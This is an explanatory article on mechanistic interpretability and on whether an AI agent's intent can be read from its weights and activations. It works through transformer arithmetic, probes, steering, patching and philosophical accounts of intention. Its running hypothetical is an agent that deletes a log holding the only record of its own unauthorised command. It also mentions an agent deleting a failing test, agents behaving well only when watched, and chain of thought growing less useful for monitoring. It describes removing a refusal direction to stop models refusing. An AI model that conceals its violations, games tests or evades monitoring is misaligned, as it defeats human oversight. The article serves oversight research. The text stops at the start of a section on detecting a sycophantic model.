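# Whether an AI's decisions and intent can be read from its weights and activations

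## How fixed weights turn a prompt into a decision

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots run on such models, and so do agents, which are programs in which the model's text sets off actions such as running a command or sending an email. When an agent does something nobody asked for, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code, the people responsible for it will want to know why, and whether it acted on purpose. They can read what the model wrote, and they can also look inside the network. The field of mechanistic interpretability does the latter, and tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computation that produces it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for success: people who understand a network's decision-making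 can predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or use their knowledge in some other way, such as to control the network better. Finding an intent (roughly, a state that represents an outcome and guides the choice of actions towards it) is a hard special case of understanding that decision-making.

A large language model is hard to understand even when all its numbers are available. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading Chinese model, can be downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face with all 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a news item on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts their size at about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Anyone with the disk space can print any of those parameters, and anyone with the hardware to run the model can also record every intermediate number it computes on the way to an answer.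 No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. Yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the page where the company's interpretability researchers publish, says in its opening that "nobody really knows how they work internally", referring to large language models.

Engineers don't write a model's weights themselves. They design a training process that produces the model's capabilities, and they don't need to understand the resulting mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues say that in almost all cases they don't understand it. Their review gives an example of how strange such a mechanism can be. A small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would do this by adding and carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

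### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. The stream at each position has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that many interpretability researchers have since adopted. In this description, each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any point it is the original token vector plus whatever the layers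 so far have added.

Every layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information from one position to another. An attention head working at position *i* computes a share *a*(*i*, *j*) for each position *j* up to and including its own, and the shares add up to 1. It then adds this to the stream at position *i*:

sum over *j* of *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*) · W_OV

Here *x*(*j*) is the residual vector at position *j*, and W_OV is a matrix fixed by training. The shares come from a second fixed matrix, W_QK, which scores how well position *i* matches each position it can read from. Elhage and colleagues show that determining where the head reads, which W_QK does, is completely separable from determining what information it moves, which W_OV does.

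The second part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. In the simplest version, each neuron multiplies the residual vector by its own input vector, then applies a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, to get its activation. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the prompt changes only how much of its fixed output vector is added.

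After the last layer, the model applies the *unembedding*, a fixed matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row and the final residual vector, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software around the model then draws a token according to these probabilities.

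Since the layers only add to the stream and the unembedding is linear, a token's score is the sum of contributions from each attention head, each MLP and the original token vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full. Real models also rescale the vector before each block, so the split is exact only if the scale is treated as a constant. An investigator can use the sum to see which components pushed directly towards an answer, but not why they did, because what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones put into the stream.

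### The same weights, different decisions

The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets: the token vectors, the attention matrices, the neurons' input and output vectors, and the unembedding. They are the same for every prompt, and in this sense they are standing dispositions, like a person's habits and knowledge. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular prompt. They are the network's state on that occasion and change with each prompt.

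The same weights can produce different decisions for "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" Both questions end with a question mark, and the model looks up the same vector for that token each time. Without further processing, it would give both questions the same answer. Elhage and colleagues examine a model with this limit, a "zero-layer" transformer that goes straight from the token vector to the unembedding. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With attention, a head at the question mark can copy information from the word "process" or "neighbour". The residual vectors at the last position then differ, so each later neuron receives different input and adds a different amount of its output vector.

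The shares *a*(*i*, *j*) are activations, because the network computes them afresh for each prompt, even though researchers, including Ferrando and colleagues, often call them "attention weights".

In some models, the prompt also affects which weights are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, which means that much of its network is divided into many parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. According to 问舟's figures, about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, less than 4%.

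Neither the weights nor the activations are enough on their own. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone with only the weights could tell that the neuron promotes "John", but would have to work out which prompts make it do so. Someone with only the activations from the Gospel prompt would see the neuron fire and could easily mistake it for a neuron about the Bible.

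### A model with two words

A tiny example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that the final residual vector has two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and that the vocabulary has two tokens: "Sure", which opens a helpful answer, and "Sorry", which opens a refusal. Let the unembedding row for "Sure" be (1, 0) and the row for "Sorry" (0, 1). The scores are

- "Sure": 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
- "Sorry": 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

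and softmax gives "Sure" a probability of *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), about 73%, which leaves 27% for "Sorry". Now add 2 to the second coordinate. The vector becomes (2, 3), the scores become 2 and 3, and the two percentages change places.

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so the vector (7, 6) would also give 73% and 27%. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) states that, in general, the difference between two scores equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Researchers therefore prefer to ask what made a model favour one answer over another, rather than what made a score high.

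The vector (2, 1) could come from the end of the question about the process, and (2, 3) from the end of the question about the neighbour. A single neuron with output vector (0, 1) could account for the difference if its activation were 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The neuron's output vector and the two unembedding rows are weights and stay the same for both prompts, so the different decisions come from the activations, 0 and 2.

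A *direction* is a vector in activation space that represents a concept. An activation's extent along that vector measures how strongly the concept is present. In the example, (0, 1) is a candidate for a "refusal" direction, and the activation's dot product with it is 1 for the process and 3 for the neighbour.

The example is simpler than a real model because its coordinates line up with the two words. Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing forces this alignment in a real residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. If we rotate the example model by 45 degrees, the activation becomes about (0.71, 2.12), the row for "Sure" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the row for "Sorry" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The scores are still 2 and 1, but neither number in the activation means "Sure" or "Sorry"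 any more. The meaning is now in the angles between the vectors. Reading a single entry of a real residual vector, such as the 4,000th, is therefore the wrong approach, and much of the work of interpreting a model is finding informative directions.

The simplest way to find such a direction is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on many harmless requests from the average on many harmful ones. If the harmful requests average (2, 3) and the harmless ones (2, 1), the difference is (0, 2), which points along the refusal direction and is the same vector that turned "Sure" into "Sorry" above. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed this difference in real chat models. Removing the resulting direction from the output of every component stopped the models from refusing.

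However, a difference of means picks up any difference between the two sets. If the harmful requests were also longer or ruder, the direction will partly represent length or rudeness, even though these aren't included in its label.

### Reading, writing and swapping

Once they have a direction, investigators can do three things with it, or with the activation as a whole.

They can read. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict one property from activations. The usual form is

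probability = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* a direction and *b* a threshold term, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With *w* = (0, 2) and *b* = −4, the activation (2, 1) gives sigmoid(−2), about 12%, and (2, 3) gives sigmoid(2), about 88%. This probe would do well as a detector of harmful requests. To train one, an investigator needs labelled examples of both kinds, and keeps some of them back to test it on.

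Ferrando and colleagues mention that a probe may have learned the task itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomised data and measure its accuracy there. A deeper problem is that a property can be present in the activations without having any effect. Suppose the little model had a third coordinate that recorded whether the prompt is in French, and both unembedding rows had a zero in that place. A probe could read the language perfectly, but changing the coordinate would not affect the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry".

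Investigators therefore also change activations. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Adding (0, 2) to (2, 1) was an example. Ferrando and colleagues cite experiments in which subtracting a multiple of a sentiment direction was enough to make a model write text with the opposite sentiment. A variant removes the activation's component along a direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Applied to (2, 3), this gives (2, 0) and an 88% chance of "Sure".

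If steering changes the behaviour, the direction has some causal effect on it, which no probe can establish. But steering doesn't show what the direction represents. In the example, (0, 1) is the unembedding row for "Sorry". Adding it makes the model refuse, but it would do that whether the vector meant "this request is harmful", "refuse" or just "begin with the word Sorry". An investigator who wants to know why the model refused needs to distinguish these meanings. Large values of *α* can also push the network into states that no real prompt would produce.

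*Patching*, the third operation, partly avoids this last problem. The investigator runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and lets the computation continue. If the neuron's activation of 2 from the question about the neighbour is put into the run on the process, the final vector becomes (2, 3) and the model most likely answers "Sorry" to a question about killing a process. In an example from the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, moving the output of one MLP from one prompt to another changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The transplanted value is at least one that the model itself produced. Zeros or random noise may not be, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that overwriting an activation with them can take the model outside its natural range and spoil the analysis. Even a clean swap gives a result only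 for that pair of prompts, and the choice of the second prompt determines which difference the experiment tests.

### Features

Investigators use probes and differences of means to look for things they already have in mind. To find out what else an activation contains, they need to break it into natural units, and neurons were the obvious candidate. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons can't be rotated freely as the residual stream can. Ferrando and colleagues note that this makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. Many neurons still seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

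A *feature* is a concept-like component of an activation, whether or not it coincides with a neuron. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, so that each interferes a little with the others. Researchers dispute how far this holds. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it only in the residual stream, and Cammarata argues that the field misread the original evidence. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and also the total strength of the features it uses. The second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input.

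### Decisions that take many tokens

The process described so far produces one token. After the software draws that token, it adds it to the text, and the model computes the next one, with attention now able to read from the new position as well. An agent that deletes a failing test may first have written thousands of tokens of reasoning, commands and comments, and read thousands more of program output. In a model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, a transcript of 10,000 tokens involves 960,000 residual vectors, one after each layer at each position. The deletion might stem from something in the activations near the start, from a build-up over several steps, or from a single word in the middle.

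The decision also depends on chance. The weights and prompt fix the probabilities, but if "Sure" has a 73% chance and "Sorry" has 27%, about one run in four opens with "Sorry", and the rest of the response follows from that word. Until that word is sampled, the runs that refuse and the runs that help have identical weights and activations, so nothing inside the network can explain why this step led to a refusal in a particular run. It makes more sense to ask why refusal had a 27% chance.

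Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. Later tokens depend on this text, and a long enough calculation has to go through it, because one pass through the network allows only as many sequential steps as its layers provide. But reading the chain of thought can't replace examining the activations, because nothing in the forward pass makes the text an accurate description of the computation that produced it. The model produces these tokens through the same unembedding and random sampling as any others.

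*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small demonstration in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count. The researchers translated its activations into a ranked list of words using the Jacobian lens, a technique they developed and describe as approximate and incomplete. Near the top were "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the next number to be written replaced these words.

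The gap between what a model writes and what it computes seems to be widening in models that do serious work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

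## What would count as an intent inside a network

Suppose a company tells an agent to free 20 gigabytes on a server, and the agent deletes a 25-gigabyte file called audit.log. The file held the only record of the commands the agent had run, including one it had no permission to run. Did the agent mean to destroy the record?

Someone could save every activation from that run and still not know whether the agent intended the loss of the record. A vector that stands for "the record is gone" might turn up because the agent wanted that outcome, merely expected it, or had just read a company rule against it. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) gives the usual philosophical account, that an intentional action is one somebody does for a reason. An investigator therefore has to decide beforehand what would make the loss of the record the agent's reason for acting.

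### Representing, predicting, preferring and intending

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding a system's actions requires finding its *propositional attitudes* as well as concepts such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Propositional attitudes are relations, such as belief, desire or intention, towards something that can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

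In the case of the log file, the agent could *represent* the loss of the record just by reading the sentence "never delete audit.log". It *predicts* the loss if it gives that outcome a high probability, as it might after finding that a scheduled job would wipe the file at midnight. It *prefers* the loss if it ranks outcomes without the record above outcomes with it, which it can do without acting on that preference. It *intends* the loss only if it chooses its actions because they lead to that outcome.

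Prediction and action are unusually close in a language model because the same output can be either. A model continuing a story about a saboteur may output the command that deletes audit.log because a saboteur would type it. If the model outputs the same command while connected to a server that runs its output, the command deletes the file.

Some attitudes are dispositional, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and others are occurrent, meaning active at a given moment. Chalmers places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. If the agent had a standing aim of hiding its own violations, it would have that aim even while translating a menu. "Delete audit.log, then report the space" would be an occurrent plan. A model can have either kind without the other. A prompt can give it a plan that it would never otherwise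 form, and a standing aim can stay dormant on every prompt that an investigator tries. Finding no plan in one run is therefore weak evidence that the model has no standing aim.

Chalmers's long-term proposal is a "thought logger", a program that would read a network's computational state and list its attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a 0.8 probability judgement that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A similar entry for the deletion would settle whether the system intended it, but in 2025 Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable technique for producing one.

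### Does an intent need an inner state?

Interpretationists think that intent lies in the pattern of behaviour. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Chalmers places Daniel Dennett in this behaviour-based tradition. Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that very simple creatures could meet the interpretationist definition, and that it doesn't presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

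An interpretationist who investigated the deletion would ask what else the agent does with records and what it would do in other circumstances, and would treat activations as supporting evidence at most. But behaviour can mislead, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. An agent may fail to achieve a goal because it lacks the ability, and an agent with bad aims may behave well when that serves them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the first problem by estimating a model's capabilities from subtasks and then measuring how far it uses them on the full task. Strategic good behaviour is harder to deal with. Interpretationists can fairly reply that the relevant pattern includes what the agent would do if it were sure that nobody was watching, but an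 investigator can observe that behaviour only by convincing the agent that nobody is.

Representationalists require an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Chalmers describes two principles that most theories of mental content combine. The information principle is that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The use principle is that a state represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Researchers can test for information with probes and for use with steering and patching. An intent needs both, and use matters more, because a state that perfectly tracks what happens to the log file but never affects a command isn't an intention to do anything.

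The most detailed standards concern belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four, and each is a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it stays consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences.
- *Uniformity*: it works the same way across subjects.
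- *Use*: it guides what the model outputs.

Herrmann and Levinstein show that a probe's accuracy alone doesn't establish what it detects. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but their examples contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had been detecting something other than truth.

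Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many theories of belief don't require inner representations. They argue for looking inside a model on practical grounds, because investigators have complete access to its internals but little behaviour to study, since a chatbot only produces text. The point about behaviour has weakened since 2024, because agents now run commands and edit files for hours.

Intent is harder to probe for than belief. Training a truth probe requires sentences known to be true or false, which are plentiful. Nobody has a comparable list of things an ordinary model intended, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about those goals.

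*Chatting with Bots* (2024) points to function vectors as candidates for intention-like states. Todd and colleagues (2023) found these vectors in language models, where each compactly represents a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. By intervening on a vector, researchers can start or interrupt its task across a wide range of inputs. Function vectors seem to resemble intentions, which succeed when the world comes to fit them, more than beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world.

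*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a study by Williams that compares two kinds of internal state, function vectors and features that directly promote particular words, with five marks of human intention. Williams finds that both can have abstract content, can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, and plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent. They meet the other two marks, commitment and fitting into a wider system of plans, less well. For example, a model writing a couplet may settle on "hat" as the final rhyme while "cat" still influences the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan and let it shape how they carry out their first one.

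Friedman and Duede mainly object that internal methods are too coarse. People can *accept* something, or treat it as settled when deciding how to act, without believing it, as a barrister may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Acceptance and belief respond differently to evidence and to practical stakes, and a probe trained on true and false sentences can't distinguish them. Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with behaviour across many contexts and then use internal tools. Their objection is strong against a probe trained on one dataset, but weaker against an intervention repeated in many contexts, which is close to what they recommend.

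Interpretationists and representationalists differ more about what an intent is than about how to look for one. If an agent reliably destroys records although no state in it represents their loss, an interpretationist could say it has an intent, while a representationalist would call the behavior a habit.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Chalmers answers such objections with thinner notions of representation and goals, which apply whether or not a system has a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. These thinner notions are enough for the company with the missing log, which mainly needs to know what goal the agent had and whether it will do the same thing again.

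### Whose intent is it?

A user might tell the agent, "I need that log gone before my boss sees it." The model would then represent concealment as the user's aim, and a probe for concealment might well fire. If the model refuses, the representation has affected its decision by pushing it away from deleting the log. If it complies, it has adopted the aim, at least for now. An investigator can test how fully it has adopted the aim by withdrawing the request and checking whether the agent still tries to delete the log.

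The same problem arises even when nobody else is in the conversation. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained to predict text learns to infer what sort of agent probably wrote it, including that agent's beliefs and goals. These representations influence the text the model generates, much as a writer's intentions influence writing. On this view, a model plays a character, so an aim found in the activations might belong to the character, and a different prompt could produce a character without that aim.

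In the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Two conversations with the same weights could then involve two agents with opposite aims.

An aim that belongs to a character the model is playing can still do harm, since a character with access to a server can delete real files. But if concealment appears only when the prompt sets up a devious assistant, an investigator can draw conclusions only about that character. The case that training put concealment into the weights is much stronger if it persists under many prompts and characters.

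### Ward's causal definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition precise enough to calculate with. Roughly, an agent that takes an action intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the outcome too. In symbols, an agent that does *a* intends *o* if there is an alternative *a′* such that

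*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed)

where *U* is how good the result is by the agent's own lights.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 3, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 7, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the payout were guaranteed anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, which is better than 7, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still get 7 from burning the garage and 0 from leaving it alone. His reason to light the fire would be unchanged, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. By design, the definition excludes what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

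The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about the world. For example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted the death and caused it, but he didn't intend to cause it by that act, because he thought the pedestrian was someone else.

Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Under it, an agent intends an outcome if it would change course once the outcome was secured by other means. They prove that this agrees with the original definition for an agent that always chooses the best available action and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain. In their test of GPT-4, a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. The model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat, but it recommended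 the aspirin when the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way. By the behavioural definition, the model in the first case had intended the user to get medical help.

In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, like Louis with his uncle. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the explicit mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The behaviour fits both accounts, but an internal reading could help distinguish them by showing whether the network represented an explosive while producing the first translation.

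### Four conditions

An investigator can draw four working conditions from these positions. None of the philosophers proposes exactly this list, and an interpretationist would rely mostly on the last two.

1. *The network represents the outcome before the act.* This comes from the representationalists, and the story of Louis shows why it matters. An agent that has no idea its act will lead to an outcome can't be acting for the sake of it.
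2. *Changing that state changes the act.* This is the use principle. The direction of the change matters too: weakening the state should make the act less likely. If it makes the act more likely, the state was holding the agent back.
3. *The model adapts its means to the outcome.* If something blocks one route, it looks for another, and if the outcome is already secure, it stops, as Ward's test requires.
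4. *The account predicts behaviour on new prompts.* This is the interpretationists' standard, and Herrmann and Levinstein's demand for uniformity is similar. For an occurrent plan, the new prompts should be close variants of the original. A claim about a standing aim has to hold up on quite different tasks.

### One deletion, three explanations

Destroying the record may have been the agent's aim when it deleted audit.log. It may have been a side effect, if the agent wanted the disk space and knew the record would go too, but didn't care. Or it may have been a mistake, if the agent took audit.log for a spare copy and thought the real record was safe elsewhere. The table applies the four conditions to the claim that the agent intended to destroy the record.

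| Condition | Aim | Side effect | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the loss of the record beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weakening that state makes deletion less likely | Yes | No | No such state to weaken |
| Adapts its means to destroying the record | Yes: if it can't delete the file, it blanks the contents | No: it deletes another large file | No: it deletes another large file |
| The claim predicts behaviour on new prompts | Yes: it tampers with records when space is plentiful | No: it deletes large files whatever they hold | No: it spares records with clear labels |

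A probe that finds "the record will be gone" just before the deletion rules out only the mistake. In the side-effect case, all four conditions hold for a different outcome, freeing 20 gigabytes. Telling the agent that audit.log is the only copy can separate a side effect from a mistake. An agent that cares about keeping records but had confused the files will then leave it alone, while an agent that never cared will delete it anyway.

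The third condition needs care, because even an agent with a hidden aim has been told to free space. The investigator should first rerun the task with the 20 gigabytes already free. If the agent still deletes audit.log, the investigator should run the task again with the record wiped from the file beforehand. An agent that deletes the file only when it contains the record was trying to get rid of the record.

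Changing one thing at a time can miss a mixed motive. Suppose the space is worth 5 to the agent, losing the record is also worth 5, and the risk of getting into trouble for deleting the file is worth −4. Deleting the file then gives 5 + 5 − 4 = 6. If the agent will get the space either way, leaving the file alone gives 5, so it still deletes the file. The same is true if the record will be lost either way. An investigator who ran only these two tests would conclude that the agent intended neither outcome. But if both outcomes are guaranteed, leaving the file alone gives 10, so the agent leaves it alone. Ward and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent intend a set of outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would have been enough to change its choice.

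## Reading the weights without running the model

All the tests in the audit.log case involve running the agent on a prompt and watching what it does, so they could miss a dormant aim. The aim would still have to be somewhere in the weights, since these determine how the model responds to every possible input. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, gives this as a reason to study weights directly. Probes and sparse autoencoders depend on the inputs the investigator uses, so they can miss behaviour that appears only when several rare conditions occur together.

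The difficulty is getting from the numbers to what they mean. For attention heads, ordinary matrix multiplication goes a long way.

### What an attention head's matrices show

An attention head's two matrices, W_QK for where it reads and W_OV for what it moves, are grids of numbers in arbitrary coordinates. They become readable when an investigator multiplies them by vectors whose meaning is known. Let *e*(*t*) be the vector that the model looks up for token *t*, and *u*(*s*) the unembedding row for token *s*. For each unit of attention that the head pays to *t*, it changes the score of *s* directly by

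*C*(*t*, *s*) = *e*(*t*) · W_OV · *u*(*s*)

Anyone with the weights can compute this for every pair of tokens without running the model. Rotating the residual stream changes all three factors but leaves *C* unchanged, so *C* doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Suppose the vocabulary is "cat" and "dog". The token vector and the unembedding row are both (1, 0) for "cat" and both (0, 1) for "dog". If W_OV has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), reading "cat" raises the score of "cat" by 3 and doesn't change the score of "dog", so this is a copying head. If the rows are (0, 3) and (3, 0), reading "cat" raises the score of "dog" instead. With 50,000 tokens, *C* has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it by its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that it keeps on the same line. The copying matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 3, and the swapping matrix has 3 and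 −3. Mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying.

An *induction head* is a copying head that continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a document and "Ada" appears again later, the head predicts "Lovelace". It needs the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. At the position of "Lovelace", the earlier head attends to the token just before and writes a transformed copy of "Ada" into the stream.
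2. At the second "Ada", the induction head looks for positions that carry such a copy of "Ada", and finds "Lovelace".
3. Its W_OV matrix copies what it finds there, which raises the score of "Lovelace".

The second step leaves a mark in the weights. Multiply the earlier head's W_OV into the later head's W_QK:

*K*(*q*, *k*) = *e*(*q*) · W_QK(later) · [*e*(*k*) · W_OV(earlier)]

In an induction head, this product is large when *q* and *k* are the same token. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the later head's keys, the vectors it matches against, come from the earlier head's output. An investigator who finds both K-composition and a copying matrix can reasonably predict how the head will behave on new text.

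However, each of these products follows only one path through the network. In a real model, a late head's input includes the summed outputs of many earlier heads and MLPs, and the number of possible paths grows very fast with depth. Neurons are even harder to analyze because their non-linear function makes what they add depend on the size of their input.

### Language models as readers

Researchers have also tried training one network to interpret another's weights. Atkinson trained 60,000 small image classifiers, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and then trained a transformer with 400 million parameters to name the object from about 400,000 of a classifier's weights. It was right 71.3% of the time. But when Atkinson scrambled a layer of neurons so that the classifiers no longer worked, the transformer still did much better than chance, so it must have relied partly on general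 statistics of the weights and not just on what the classifier would do.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT used a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without special training. They gave Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. In the simplest test, four networks played simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. The prompt told Astra to work from the weights, without code or a calculator, and Astra named all four games. Willison (2026) reproduces the prompt in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*.

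The task was easier than it sounds because each input to these networks corresponded to a square on the board, and the prompt labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned the first layer into a heatmap of the board with three lines of Python. In the heatmap for Breakout, the player's weights form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves.

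The experiments also differed in which tools Astra could use. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, reviewed each one and found that Astra worked from the printed numbers alone only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For anything resembling a language model, it could use a Python session to multiply matrices.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu trained new networks, wrote the grading rules before first calling Claude, and usually gave Claude three to five attempts per network. Claude recognised all ten untrained control networks as untrained. The two studies' setups differ too much to rank the readers from the table, but the table shows which tasks were hard.

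| Task | GPT-6 Astra, Takehi and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, Kundu |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games (14 of 20 attempts) |
| Name the shape a network draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 2 of 3 shapes (9 of 15 attempts) |
| Name a small language model's training language | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find its copying heads | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Included the measured head in 15 of 15 attempts |
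| Pick the sycophantic model from weights alone | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Pick it with attention patterns visible | 3 of 3 pairs | 3 of 3 pairs (6 of 6 attempts) |

The results on copying heads are the strongest, because both studies could check the answers by running the models. Kundu removed the token vectors and the unembedding, so nothing left in the network identified any character. Claude still rebuilt the analysis of Elhage and colleagues in every attempt, including K-composition, although no prompt mentioned it. Every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out.

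### Finding the sycophant

A sycophantic model agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. Of the traits in these studies, sycophancy is the closest to what an investigator of intent would look for.

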